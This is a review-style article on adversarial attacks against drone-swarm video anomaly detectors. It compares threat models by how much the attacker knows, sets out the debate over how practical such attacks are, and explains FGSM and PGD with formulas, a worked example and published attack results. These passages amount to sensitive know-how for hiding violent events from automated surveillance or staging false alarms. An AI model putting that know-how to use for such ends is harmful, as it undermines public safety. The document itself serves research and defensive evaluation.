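# Attacks on camera-equipped drone swarms that look for abnormal behaviour, when the attacker knows the neural network

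## How a drone swarm looks for abnormal behaviour, and what an attacker may know

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share a task and exchange information, with little or no direct piloting. Several cameras cover more ground than one and show the same spot from different sides, so researchers have proposed swarms for search and rescue, wildfire inspection, wildlife observation and surveillance. A surveillance swarm may look for abnormal behaviour, such as a fight or a robbery in a public place. Because people tire of watching video and a swarm produces many streams at once, software called a video anomaly detector screens the video first. It scores each stretch of video for how abnormal it looks and alerts an operator when the score is high.

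Most current detectors rely on a neural network, a program whose output depends on many numbers learned from example videos. In 2013 two research groups independently found a method for computing small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that make a neural network misclassify it. An attacker who knows a swarm's network could try the same method to keep an assault from raising an alarm or to cause a false alarm. It is hard to say how well this would work outside a laboratory, because no published experiment seems to have attacked a complete swarm of this kind. Researchers have mostly tested the parts of such a system one at a time.

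### From the camera to the alarm

In outline, the drone's camera records a frame, and software either finds the people in it or condenses a short run of frames into a list of numbers (features) that summarise what the frames contain and how it moves. A model then turns the features or the body positions into an anomaly score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system sends a message to an operator, the other drones or a central computer, and the drones may change course for a better view. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more events.

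Who receives the message depends on how the swarm is organised. *Drone swarm strategy for the detection and tracking of occluded targets* (Amala Arokia Nathan, Kurmi and Bimber, 2023) describes centralised control, in which one drone or an outside computer handles the communication and plans the moves. Under decentralised control, the drones exchange messages and each computes its own next step. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to UAV Swarming for Ground Surveillance* describes a centralised surveillance mission. A platform releases the drones, they search, and a controller assigns some of them to follow each target while the swarm keeps looking for others. When a target disappears behind an obstacle or takes evasive action, the controller reassigns drones to find it again. Evasion in that mission means getting out of the camera's view, whereas a person who attacks the neural network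 may stay in plain sight.

Singh, Patil and Omkar (2018), in *Eye in the Sky*, built the first part of this chain to detect violence, using a single drone. A small Parrot quadcopter sent its images to Amazon's cloud servers, where a neural network found 10,558 of the 10,863 people in them (97.2%). A second network used a cropped image of each person to estimate the positions of 14 points on the body, such as the neck, elbows and knees. It placed 87.6% of the points within five pixels of the correct position, but only about 60% of the wrists. The system joined the points into a stick figure, computed the angles between the limbs and passed them to a support vector machine, a classifier that is not a neural network. The classifier assigned one of six labels: punching, kicking, stabbing, shooting, strangling or neutral.

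The labels were right 88.8% of the time, compared with 77.8% for an earlier system on the same images. Kicking was the easiest act to recognise (94%) and shooting the hardest (82%). Accuracy fell from 94.1% with one violent person in the picture to 84.0% with five. Singh and colleagues suggest that the first network misses people in more crowded scenes, or that the second misplaces their limbs, and the wrong pose then leads to a wrong label. An attacker could therefore change the label by causing an error at an earlier stage, without fooling the final classifier directly.

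These figures probably overstate how well the system would work in practice. Twenty-five people aged 18 to 25 acted the violence, and the drone filmed them from a height of two to eight metres. Singh and colleagues split the images at random into training and test sets, so the same 25 people almost certainly appear in both. Nearly half the people in the images were violent, whereas hardly anyone in a real square is. The paper does not report separately how often the system mislabelled peaceful people, which is the figure an operator would want most. The system also works on single images, so it cannot use motion.

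A real swarm has flown using the later part of the chain, from score to change of course. Amala Arokia Nathan and her co-authors started with simulations, in which ten drones revealed up to 72% of a person hidden under trees, compared with 35% for five drones and 22% for three.

 

In *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation* (2025), Amala Arokia Nathan, Strand and colleagues flew six drones over woodland and open ground. Each drone streams video to a computer on the ground, where a detector marks the pixels whose colour or temperature stands out from the background. The computer lays the marked images over one another. Leaves block a different spot from each viewpoint and largely cancel out, while the target remains. A point that three drones out of five have marked counts as 60% visible. The computer then groups neighbouring pixels into clusters.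 If the strongest cluster scores more than twice as high as the second strongest, the drones close in on it; otherwise they spread into a line and keep searching. Each round takes about 0.7 seconds for computing and data transfer, plus the flight to the next position. The three field trials involved a moving car, a lying and a standing person, and two people walking. On average, 93.2% of detections were correct, the swarm detected 95.9% of the targets it should have, and its position estimates were off by 0.39 metres.

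This swarm uses the Reed–Xiaoli detector, a statistical method from 1990 that compares pixels with their background and needs no training data. The group ran a neural network, YOLO-World, only for comparison. "Abnormal" here means an odd colour or temperature, not odd behaviour, so a man asleep under a tree and a man with a knife would give much the same signal. The detector has no neural network weights to steal, and the software is public anyway. Leaving out the neural network rules out one family of attacks, but it doesn't make the swarm hard to mislead. Hot patches of ground caused some false detections, and when several targets look about equally abnormal, the swarm follows none of them.

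### How a detector learns what "abnormal" means

*Eye in the Sky* used a fixed list of violent acts. No such list is complete, and Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) add in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* that the same behaviour can be normal under some conditions and abnormal under others. An alternative is to train a model on normal video alone and flag whatever departs from it. *FTDMamba* (2026) does this with drone footage. Such a model can also flag harmless events that its training videos didn't include. In a comparison by Sultani and colleagues, one detector of this type had a false alarm rate of 27.2% on normal videos.

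The other way is to show the model abnormal videos as well, and here the cost of labelling gets in the way. Someone would have to mark the start and end of every event in many hours of footage. Sultani and colleagues settled for weak labels, which state only whether a video contains an abnormal event somewhere. They collected 1,900 surveillance videos, 128 hours in all, half of them with events of 13 kinds such as fighting, burglary and road accidents. The method cuts each video into 32 segments, and a network gives every segment a score between 0 and 1. Training then takes one abnormal and one normal video and looks only at the highest score in each. Leaving aside two smaller terms, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

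loss = max(0, 1 − highest score in the abnormal video + highest score in the normal video).

If the highest score is 0.9 in the abnormal video and 0.2 in the normal one, the loss is 0.3. If both are 0.5, the loss is 1. The top-scoring segment of the abnormal video is the best guess at where the event is. The top-scoring segment of the normal video is the harmless moment that looks most like an event to the network, so pushing its score down trains the network to avoid its most likely false alarm. The two smaller terms reward scores that change smoothly between segments and stay low in most of them, because real events tend to be short. Gianchandani, Tirupattur and Shah still use weak labelling in *Weakly-Supervised Spatiotemporal Anomaly Detection* (2026), where they train on whole-video labels and try to find the region of the frame as well as the moment.

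Researchers usually grade these detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of abnormal frames the detector catches against the share of normal frames it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a random abnormal frame scores higher than a random normal one, so a perfect detector reaches 100% and guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, normal frames tend to outscore abnormal ones. The detector of Sultani and colleagues reached 75.41%, so the normal frame scored higher in about one pair out of four. An ordinary classifier with the same whole-video labels got 50%.

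AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a swarm in the air has to use one. At a threshold of 0.5, the same detector had a false alarm rate of 1.9% on normal videos. If that rate counts frames, as the rest of the evaluation does, it amounts to a little over a minute of false alarm per camera per hour, or about seven minutes across six drones. The detector missed a burglary because the scene was dark, raised alarms over insects in front of the lens, and flagged a crowd that had gathered to watch a relay race. Later detectors score much higher on the standard tests, but Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025), in *FrameShield*, found that the best of them often barely beat random guessing within the abnormal portions of the test material. A detector can therefore have a good overall score and still be poor at identifying when the event takes place.

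Most of the footage behind these scores was filmed from a different height than drone footage. *A Lightweight Video Anomaly Detection Model with Weak Supervision* (2023) describes two common test collections, ShanghaiTech and UCF-Crime (the videos of Sultani and colleagues), both recorded by fixed surveillance cameras. Sultani and colleagues excluded hand-held footage. Drone footage has a moving background and shows people from above. The collection of drone videos in *FTDMamba* contains 240 abnormal events of 12 kinds, mostly traffic events such as illegal lane changes, breakdowns and pedestrians on the road, and none of the 12 kinds is violence between people.

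### Architecture, weights and levels of knowledge

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, write it as x_adv = x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the change. In most attacks, the size of δ must stay below a limit ε, the perturbation budget, so that people don't notice the change. In their example, a network recognises a robin with 98.23% confidence, but names something else after each pixel changes by at most 4/255, or four steps on a brightness scale of 255. An adversarial patch, by contrast, is a visible printed pattern computed to mislead a vision model through a camera.

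How well an attacker can compute δ depends on what they know, and "knowing the neural network" can mean knowing only its architecture or also its weights. The architecture is the network's layers, their sizes and their connections. In the scoring part of the detector by Sultani and colleagues, 4,096 input numbers feed a layer of 512 units, then a layer of 32, then a single output. The weights are the numbers that the network acquires in training, and the scoring part alone has about 2.1 million of them. Two laboratories could train the same architecture on different videos and end up with different weights, so an attacker may learn the architecture from a published paper or a supplier's brochure without learning anything about the weights.

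To compute the gradient exactly, an attacker needs both the architecture and the weights. The gradient is a list of how much the output changes when each input pixel changes slightly, so it shows the attacker which pixels to change and in which direction. For one colour frame from the *Eye in the Sky* drone, the list would have nearly 2.8 million entries. An attacker who knows only the architecture has to train a substitute network and hope that its gradient resembles the real one.

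The standard names for these situations come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST (2025) issued the current edition of its taxonomy, the work of Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows:

- In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the system. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and gives the main reason for studying it as testing a system against the worst case. The term also covers attackers who know the defences.
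- In a grey-box attack the attacker has part of the knowledge. NIST's own example is someone who knows the architecture and lacks the weights.
- In a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model, and may only be able to send it inputs and read the outputs.

NIST's general definition of white-box knowledge includes the training data, so an attacker who had every weight but none of the training videos would count as grey-box. NIST's chapter on attacks of this type requires only the architecture and weights, as do Guo and colleagues. That definition suits this problem because the architecture and weights are enough to compute the gradient. The distinction between grey-box and white-box can also be unclear in practice. Nafez and colleagues note that current detectors rely heavily on pretrained feature extractors such as CLIP, a model that relates images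 to text. Several of these are publicly available to download, so an attacker who learns which one a swarm uses may have a large share of its weights without stealing anything.

What an attacker can learn also depends on where the network runs. *Eye in the Sky* kept only short-term navigation on the drone and did the recognition in the cloud, and the woodland swarm computed everything on a ground station, so capturing a drone of either kind would not hand over the detector. A swarm that runs its network on board would be more exposed to capture. Black-box access is also difficult, because an outsider cannot easily feed images to somebody else's swarm and read the scores. A bystander might see, at most, whether the drones turn.

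### Hiding an event, or inventing one

An attacker may want a missed event, where the score of a violent scene drops below the threshold and no alarm follows, or a false alarm, where the score of a harmless scene rises above it. The attack that Nafez and colleagues use to test detectors lowers the scores of abnormal frames and raises those of normal ones. NIST classifies both errors as integrity violations, in which deliberate interference makes a system produce the predictions an adversary wants.

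A false alarm from a fixed camera mainly wastes an operator's time, though enough of them may lead the operator to ignore the next one or raise the threshold. If a swarm steers by its own alarms, drones that converge on a staged event also leave another place unobserved, so a false alarm in one street could hide a real event in another. This is a plausible inference from how the woodland swarm moves, but nobody appears to have tested it.

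"Attacker" is a technical term here and implies nothing about who is in the right. The attacker may be a burglar, a group that wants to draw the drones away from a border crossing, or someone who has done nothing wrong and objects to being filmed. Guo and colleagues list protection from unauthorised facial recognition among the beneficial uses of the same techniques. The swarm's owner may also attack it to find faults before others do. Attackers differ in what they are likely to know. The owner has the weights, an insider or a foreign intelligence service might obtain them, and a passer-by who dislikes surveillance can usually do little more than guess at the model.

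Nafez and colleagues call the resistance of weakly supervised detectors to attack "largely unexplored", and that is for recorded video, without any drone. The main experiments so far cover the problem in pieces:

| Work | Camera | What counts as abnormal | Neural network in the detector | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | One drone, 2–8 m up | Five kinds of acted violence | Yes, with another classifier for the final label | No |
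| Amala Arokia Nathan and colleagues | Six drones | Unusual colour or temperature | No | No |
| Sultani and colleagues | Fixed cameras | 13 kinds of real event | Yes | No |
| Nafez and colleagues | Recorded test videos, largely from fixed cameras | Crimes, accidents and other unusual events | Yes | Yes, by altering the video data |

The only deliberate attack in the table changes the video after the camera has recorded it. An attacker on the ground would have to get the same effect through the lens of a moving drone, and probably through several lenses at once.

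## Three views of how much the attacker's knowledge matters

No attack on a complete swarm has been published, so people have to judge the danger from related cases, and they reach different conclusions. Many security researchers want designers to assume that the attacker knows everything about the network. Sceptics answer that laboratory attacks overstate the danger, because real attackers seldom have that knowledge and have easier options. A third view is that fooling one drone achieves little when several others are watching the same place.

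### Designing for an attacker who knows everything

This position goes back at least to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. Armies lose equipment and people talk, so a cipher that is safe only while nobody knows how it works won't stay safe for long. The comparison with a swarm is fairly direct, since drones crash, and a drone that runs the detector on board carries a copy of the neural network.

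Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply Kerckhoffs's principle to neural networks. They advise anyone who tests a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works, and they consider it unreasonable to expect the method to stay secret even when outsiders have no access to the model. They accept small secrets if the defender can quickly replace them after a leak and an attacker cannot work them out by feeding inputs to the system and studying its outputs. An encryption key meets both conditions, and so do random numbers that the system draws afresh for every image. A fixed set of random numbers added to the output would not, because an attacker could find them by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

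The weights of a swarm's network are a poor secret by this standard, because replacing them means retraining the network and loading it onto every machine that runs it. Even then, the leaked weights may still help an attacker, since, as Carlini and colleagues note, an adversarial example computed on one network often works on another with different training data and a different architecture. It is less clear that an outsider could work out the weights from the swarm's behaviour, since a bystander sees little of the network's output. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum for a convincing test, in which the attacker at least knows the architecture and training method and can send the model inputs. With a swarm, the ability to send inputs is the hardest of these for an outsider to get.

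Testing against an all-knowing attacker is useful even if no such attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system will almost always look like one that never fails. A tester who has the network can search for the failure directly, and if a determined search finds nothing, a failure probably won't happen by accident either. Six drones filming 30 frames a second would take about 64 days of continuous flight to record a billion frames, so this fault would occur by chance about once every two months, but someone who knew how to trigger it could use it in every burglary.

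The result also carries over to weaker attackers, because a detector that withstands someone who has the weights should withstand someone who doesn't. A detector tested only against ill-informed attackers may fail as soon as the weights leak. But as Carlini and colleagues themselves stress, an attack can fail because the tester carried it out badly, so a successful attack is stronger evidence about the detector than a failed one.

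None of this shows how often such attacks happen, and not everyone who wants designers to prepare for them claims that they are common. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, say that designers should want security against white-box attacks, but call black-box attacks more practical because companies seldom publish their models' parameters. Carlini and colleagues write that when a defence is meant for security, the assumed attacker should resemble a real one. They concede that where attacks are very unlikely and mistakes under attack do little harm, a defence may not be worth any loss of ordinary accuracy. Much of the dispute is about which systems meet those two conditions.

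### The case that laboratory attacks overstate the danger

Some of the doubts are physical. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a camera in a moving car sees a stop sign from many distances and angles, while the alterations then known worked only over a narrow range. The car would misread the sign in a few frames, read it correctly in most, and still stop. They left open whether any pattern could work under most viewing conditions. If none could, they thought adversarial examples might end up as "a curiosity with little practical impact".

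Five months later, three of the four researchers answered their own question. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported a method that fooled two standard object detectors and also worked with physical objects. However, the method needed changes to the image large enough for people to see, so the sceptics' view still has some support.

A drone varies its distance and angle even more than a car does, so the original argument should apply more strongly to a swarm, at least when the attacker wants to hide something. To hide a fight, a pattern has to keep the anomaly score below the threshold for as long as the fight lasts. A pattern meant to cause a false alarm may need to work in only a few frames if the system alerts the operator after a single high score.

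Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, question why an attacker would bother with tiny changes to a picture. They complain that research on defences mostly studies "toy games", in which the attacker gets a random picture and may alter it only very slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found none. People who stream boxing matches illegally get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines can buy a clear spray that is supposed to overexpose photographs of the number plate. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

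An attacker can even leave the scene unchanged and hope the network makes an ordinary mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Anyone can try this against a swarm. The detector of Sultani and colleagues missed a burglary in the dark and raised an alarm over a crowd at a relay race, so a burglar might wait for nightfall, and a group wanting to attract the drones might gather somewhere. Against such people, a defence that stops computed patterns but causes more ordinary errors makes the swarm less secure.

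Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make a similar case from real incidents in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They write that attackers use "simple tactics" against machine-learning systems, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that, in network intrusion detection, a real attacker has no access to a deployed model's gradients and outsiders are not supposed to be able to query it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that academics often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is one part of a longer chain.

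The record of past attacks is less useful for surveillance than it looks, because operators notice false alarms but may never learn that somebody hid from a detector. Swarms that look for violence are also too new for anyone to know how people usually attack them.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the sceptical case into a calculation. Suppose that an ordinary model is right in a share A of cases, that a share p of its inputs are attacks, and that every attack on it succeeds. A hardened model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs, but its accuracy is lower by z. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

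z = p × A.

With A at 95% and p at 1%, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, even before counting the extra expense of training. Raff and colleagues put p close to zero for white-box attacks and rate them "Impractical" for the average company, because someone who already has the model and its data probably has easier ways to do harm. They rate evasion attacks by someone with partial or no knowledge of the model as realistic. They base these ratings on their judgement, not on a count of attacks.

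They acknowledge that the result changes when an error under attack costs more than an ordinary one. If it costs r times as much, the same balance gives

z = r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p).

Suppose one input in a thousand is an attack and A is still 95%. If all errors are equally bad, hardening is worth at most about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. If missing a deliberately hidden assault is a hundred times as bad as an ordinary error, hardening is worth up to about 8.6 points. Nobody knows p or r for a swarm, so people who agree on the formula can still disagree about what to do.

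Raff and colleagues also name exceptions, and a surveillance swarm could fall under several of them. They recommend hardening after a data theft, for models in software that an attacker can obtain and take apart, and for governments, whose opponents include other states. A police or border swarm belongs to a government, and an attacker can take apart a drone that has the detector on board. The sceptics could therefore be right about ordinary companies without their argument applying to surveillance swarms.

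Other critics grant that real attackers may not compute gradients, but doubt that this makes a system safe. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. This attacker needs no gradient, but does need to see how well each attempt worked, and outsiders have little chance of seeing that when they attack a swarm. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) mentions more than 9,000 phishing websites that got past a commercial detector, and treats them as a sign that criminals are turning to adversarial techniques. It adds that these criminals rely on their knowledge of phishing, so their methods may differ from those in computer vision research. The websites are good evidence that attackers adapt to a detector, but they don't show that attackers need its weights.

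Carlini and colleagues agree that the toy games, which strictly limit pixel changes, don't match real threats. They defend the test by arguing that a network which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. This is convincing for an attacker who can edit the video and make bigger edits. The conclusion needs a separate test for someone on the ground, who can make big changes to a jacket but can't set each pixel that a drone's camera records.

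Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both the paper with Carlini and colleagues and the one with Gilmer and colleagues, and the second includes his disagreement with his co-authors. They hold that a model that makes more mistakes overall should be easier to attack. He replies that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find one, whether it works every time and whether other models make it too. This is probably the best answer to the knocked-over stop sign. A burglar who relies on darkness can work only at night, and only if the drones have no thermal cameras, whereas a pattern that reliably lowered the anomaly score would also work at noon and could be printed for other people. Goodfellow also doesn't want designers to assume constant attack. He and two colleagues found in one comparison that a hardened image classifier was worth using only if attackers were present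 at least 7.1% of the time.

### The case that numbers protect the swarm

Researchers who build robot swarms often give robustness as a reason for using many machines, because if one fails, the others carry on. Nobody seems to have made this argument in full for a camera swarm whose neural network the attacker knows. It has to be pieced together from the general claim, the woodland swarm of Amala Arokia Nathan and colleagues, and what Lu and colleagues wrote about viewing angles, though they had a single car in mind.

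An attacker's pattern might largely cancel out when the computer combines the drones' pictures, as the leaves did in the woodland trials. A printed jacket that misleads the drone overhead could look stretched to a drone at the side, and a drone on the far side may not see the print at all. If a pattern works only over a narrow range of distances and angles, several cameras are unlikely to be within that range at once, and the correct results from the other drones can outweigh the wrong one. The weights would then help an attacker less than they seem to. The attacker can use them to compute how the network reacts to a given image, but they don't reveal where six moving cameras will be or what each will record.

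Having more drones may also help if someone hacks or captures one and makes it send false reports, because the others can compare those reports with their own. Designers of cooperating cars already use checks of this kind, in which a car compares the cars' combined result with what its own sensors detect.

This all depends on the drones making different mistakes. The positions of leaves are unrelated to those of the cameras, but an attacker can try to design a pattern that works from several sides. The drones may also make the same mistakes because they run the same network. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain that cars that exchange features usually share a model because they can't combine the features properly otherwise. A manufacturer therefore trains one model and distributes it to every car.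 Tao and colleagues assume that whoever takes over one car gets the architecture and weights used by all of them. In a swarm built this way, each additional drone adds a viewpoint but also gives an attacker another chance to obtain the network.

Cross-checks are also vulnerable to a legitimate member that an attacker has taken over. Encryption keeps outsiders off the radio link, but it doesn't stop such a member, which receives the data that members exchange to check one another. Tao and colleagues, who studied cars, point out that these data reveal which areas the other cars see poorly. An attacker can place a false object in one of those areas, where no other car can see well enough to contradict it. In simulation, their attack got past one such check far more often than earlier attacks had. Because the simulated cars used laser scanners, the result applies more to the logic of cross-checking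 than to drones with cameras.

A defender of redundancy could answer that drones don't have to exchange features. If they exchange only alarms or scores, the owner can give each drone a different network, so capturing one drone reveals only one of six networks. This should help, though probably less than it seems, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. The owner also has to choose which error to guard against. Letting any single drone raise the alarm makes hiding harder but false alarms easier to trigger, while a majority rule does the opposite.

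### The facts on which the views depend

To some extent the views are compatible. Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for design, and a designer can follow it without believing that well-informed attackers are common. The real conflicts are over facts that experiments or records could settle:

- How much more can an attacker do with the weights than with a similar public network, or with no network at all?
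- Does a printed pattern keep working while the cameras move?
- Do several drones make the same mistake at the same moment?
- Who attacks systems like this, and by what means?

Supporters of worst-case testing would have to reconsider if its results poorly predicted what happens in flight. For example, testers with full access might easily defeat a network on a computer, then fail against the same network in the air with every printed pattern they tried. An owner who had chosen a detector for its worst-case score would then be guarding against attacks that don't work in flight. The case for acting on such tests would also weaken if the available defences made a swarm miss more events through ordinary errors than attackers could hide.

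The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be a well-documented case of someone outside research using a computed pattern to get past a working camera system. An experiment could also undercut the sceptics' two main points, that the attacker lacks access to the network and that the camera moves, if a pattern made without the weights kept working through an ordinary flight.

The redundancy argument would fail if one pattern lowered the scores of most drones in a swarm at once, even though they viewed it from different sides, or if one captured drone could change the joint decision despite the cross-checks. If drones with identical networks made errors at different moments, using many drones would offer some protection even after the weights had leaked.

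## Why access to the model makes an attack strong

An attacker who has the network's architecture and weights can reuse the procedure that trained it to work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken, often in a fraction of a second. Sceptics doubt that an attacker will get hold of a swarm's network, but it is easier to measure how much the network would help an attacker who had it, because anyone can run the experiment on a computer.

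### Training in reverse

Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the output is when a network with weights θ receives the image x and the correct answer is y. For an abnormal scene, a common choice is L = −log(score), so a score of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05 and a score of 0.05 gives 3.0. During training, software computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

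An attacker who has the network's weights can hold them fixed and compute how the loss would change with each pixel value. This is the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers from the output to the input and computes the whole gradient in one pass. An attacker without the weights, who could only submit images and read exact scores, could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ten queries a second a single gradient would take more than four hours. Quicker estimation methods exist, but they still need many queries.

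The simplest attack to use this gradient is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The sign is +1 where brightening a pixel raises the loss and −1 where darkening it does. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, however strongly the pixel affects the loss, because the limit ε applies to each pixel separately. Changing a pixel with little influence doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

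For a linear model, no other attack within the budget does more damage. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a total called the logit, which a fixed formula converts into a score between 0 and 1. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, FGSM shifts the logit by

shift = ε · m · n.

The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They set ε to a quarter of the range from black to white, which is large, though people can still read the digits.

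### A worked example

A hypothetical linear detector has 150,528 inputs, with weights of either +0.01 or −0.01. A violent scene gives a logit of +2, so its score is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. The alarm threshold is a score of 0.5, or a logit of 0.

The attacker may change each input by at most ε = 0.5/255, half of one brightness step. With the signs taken from the gradient, every change pushes the logit down, and the shift is

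(0.5/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 2.95.

The logit falls to −0.95 and the score to about 0.28, so the alarm stays silent. An attacker who doesn't know the weights and picks the signs at random changes the picture just as much, but the pushes nearly all cancel out. The typical shift is then

(0.5/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.008,

and the score stays at 0.88. The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of inputs, about 388. For random signs to have the same typical effect, the attacker would have to change every value by about 194 brightness steps out of 255, which would wreck the picture.

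The attacker doesn't need to get every sign right. If a share q of the signs is correct, the shift is (2q − 1) × 2.95, so getting 84% right is enough to silence this alarm. An imperfect copy of the network could therefore still be useful to the attacker.

Ordinary image files can't store a change of half a brightness step because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, they discard anything finer than 1/255, which is one whole step. In the example, the attacker could instead change just over 51,000 of the values, about a third, by one whole step each. This exceeds the budget, but a person would hardly notice it.

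The ratio of 388 comes from a detector invented to make the arithmetic easy. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO made a similar comparison on a real deep network. They had trained the object detector YOLOv3 to find military and civilian vehicles in infrared footage. With full access to it, they computed one faint pattern that changed each pixel by at most 8/255, and added it to the video frames. They measured the damage by mean average precision, which reflects both how many vehicles the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct.

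The computed pattern lowered this measure by 88.6% on average, at distances between 1 and 4.5 kilometres. The same pattern with its pixels shuffled lowered it by 16.1%, and random noise under the same size limit lowered it by less than 1%. Most of the effect therefore came from knowing where to put each change. The footage came from long-range cameras, not drones, and the pattern was added to the video digitally.

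### Deep networks and smaller steps

The gradient of the linear detector's logit is the same for every image, because it is the list of weights. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the image, so it changes as the attacker alters the image. The gradient at the original image therefore accurately predicts the effect of only small changes. If darkening a region lowered the anomaly score for the first two brightness steps and raised it after that, a single jump of four steps would overshoot. An attacker who darkened the region one step at a time and recomputed the gradient after each step would stop near the lowest score.

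Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are still close enough to linear for FGSM's single step to work, because designers choose nearly linear building blocks to make the networks easier to train. In their tests, FGSM caused one deep network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits and another to misclassify 87.15% of the altered small colour photographs.

Later work casts doubt on their explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how a network's output changes along a straight line from the original image, and found more bends in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The attack leaves the region where the linear approximation is exact, yet it often succeeds anyway.

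Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Each round computes

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) ),

where x_t is the image after t rounds and α is the size of one step. The symbol Π stands for a projection: if a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, the attack sets it back to the limit. A pixel that starts at brightness 100 with a budget of four steps stays between 96 and 104, however many rounds there are. With a single round and α = ε, starting from the original image, PGD is the same as FGSM.

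An attacker with the gradient doesn't depend on a lucky starting point, even though a deep network's loss has many separate peaks and PGD climbs whichever is nearest. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around the same image, and repeated the test for several images. The loss levelled off after a few rounds and ended at a similar height each time, although the final images were quite different from one another. Some of the successful changes ran against the gradient at the original image, which helps to explain why recomputing the gradient is useful.

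"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectures that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better than projected gradient descent (PGD). The conjecture extrapolates from experiments on small images, and the paper allows that stronger adversarial examples may exist that such attacks rarely find. In the same paper, a network hardened against attack labelled 46% of small photographs correctly when the attacker had full access to it, and 64% when the attacker did not.

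### Seven published detectors under attack

Nafez and colleagues adapted PGD to video anomaly detection. Instead of a loss, their version uses the anomaly score S of every frame:

V_(t+1) = V_t + Y · α · sign(∇S(V_t)).

V_t is the video after t rounds. Y is +1 for normal frames, which raises their scores, and −1 for abnormal frames, which lowers their scores. The total change to any pixel stays within ε. The experiments ran 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.5/255, the same limit as in the worked example, against seven published detectors on five collections of test videos. Two of the detectors are each missing a result for one collection.

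| Test videos | Content | Detectors | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | Small surveillance collection | 7 | 92.3–98.7% | 2.4–7.3% |
| ShanghaiTech | Streets, 13 scenes | 7 | 93.9–98.1% | 0.6–11.2% |
| TAD | Road traffic | 6 | 88.3–92.9% | 0.9–9.5% |
| UCF-Crime | Crimes and accidents | 7 | 80.7–88.0% | 0.0–11.8% |
| MSAD | Assault, fighting, fire and other events | 6 | 80.5–86.8% | 1.3–12.1% |

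VAD-CLIP, a detector built on CLIP, had the best score on UCF-Crime, but the attack reduced it from 88.0% to 8.2%. Under attack, the detector gave the normal frame a higher abnormality score than the abnormal frame in about 92 of every 100 pairs, as the attacker intended.

The attack can impose this order even on a detector that could barely tell when an accident happens. On the abnormal videos of TAD alone, a detector called MGFN scored 51.6% without an attack, barely better than guessing, and 11.7% under attack.

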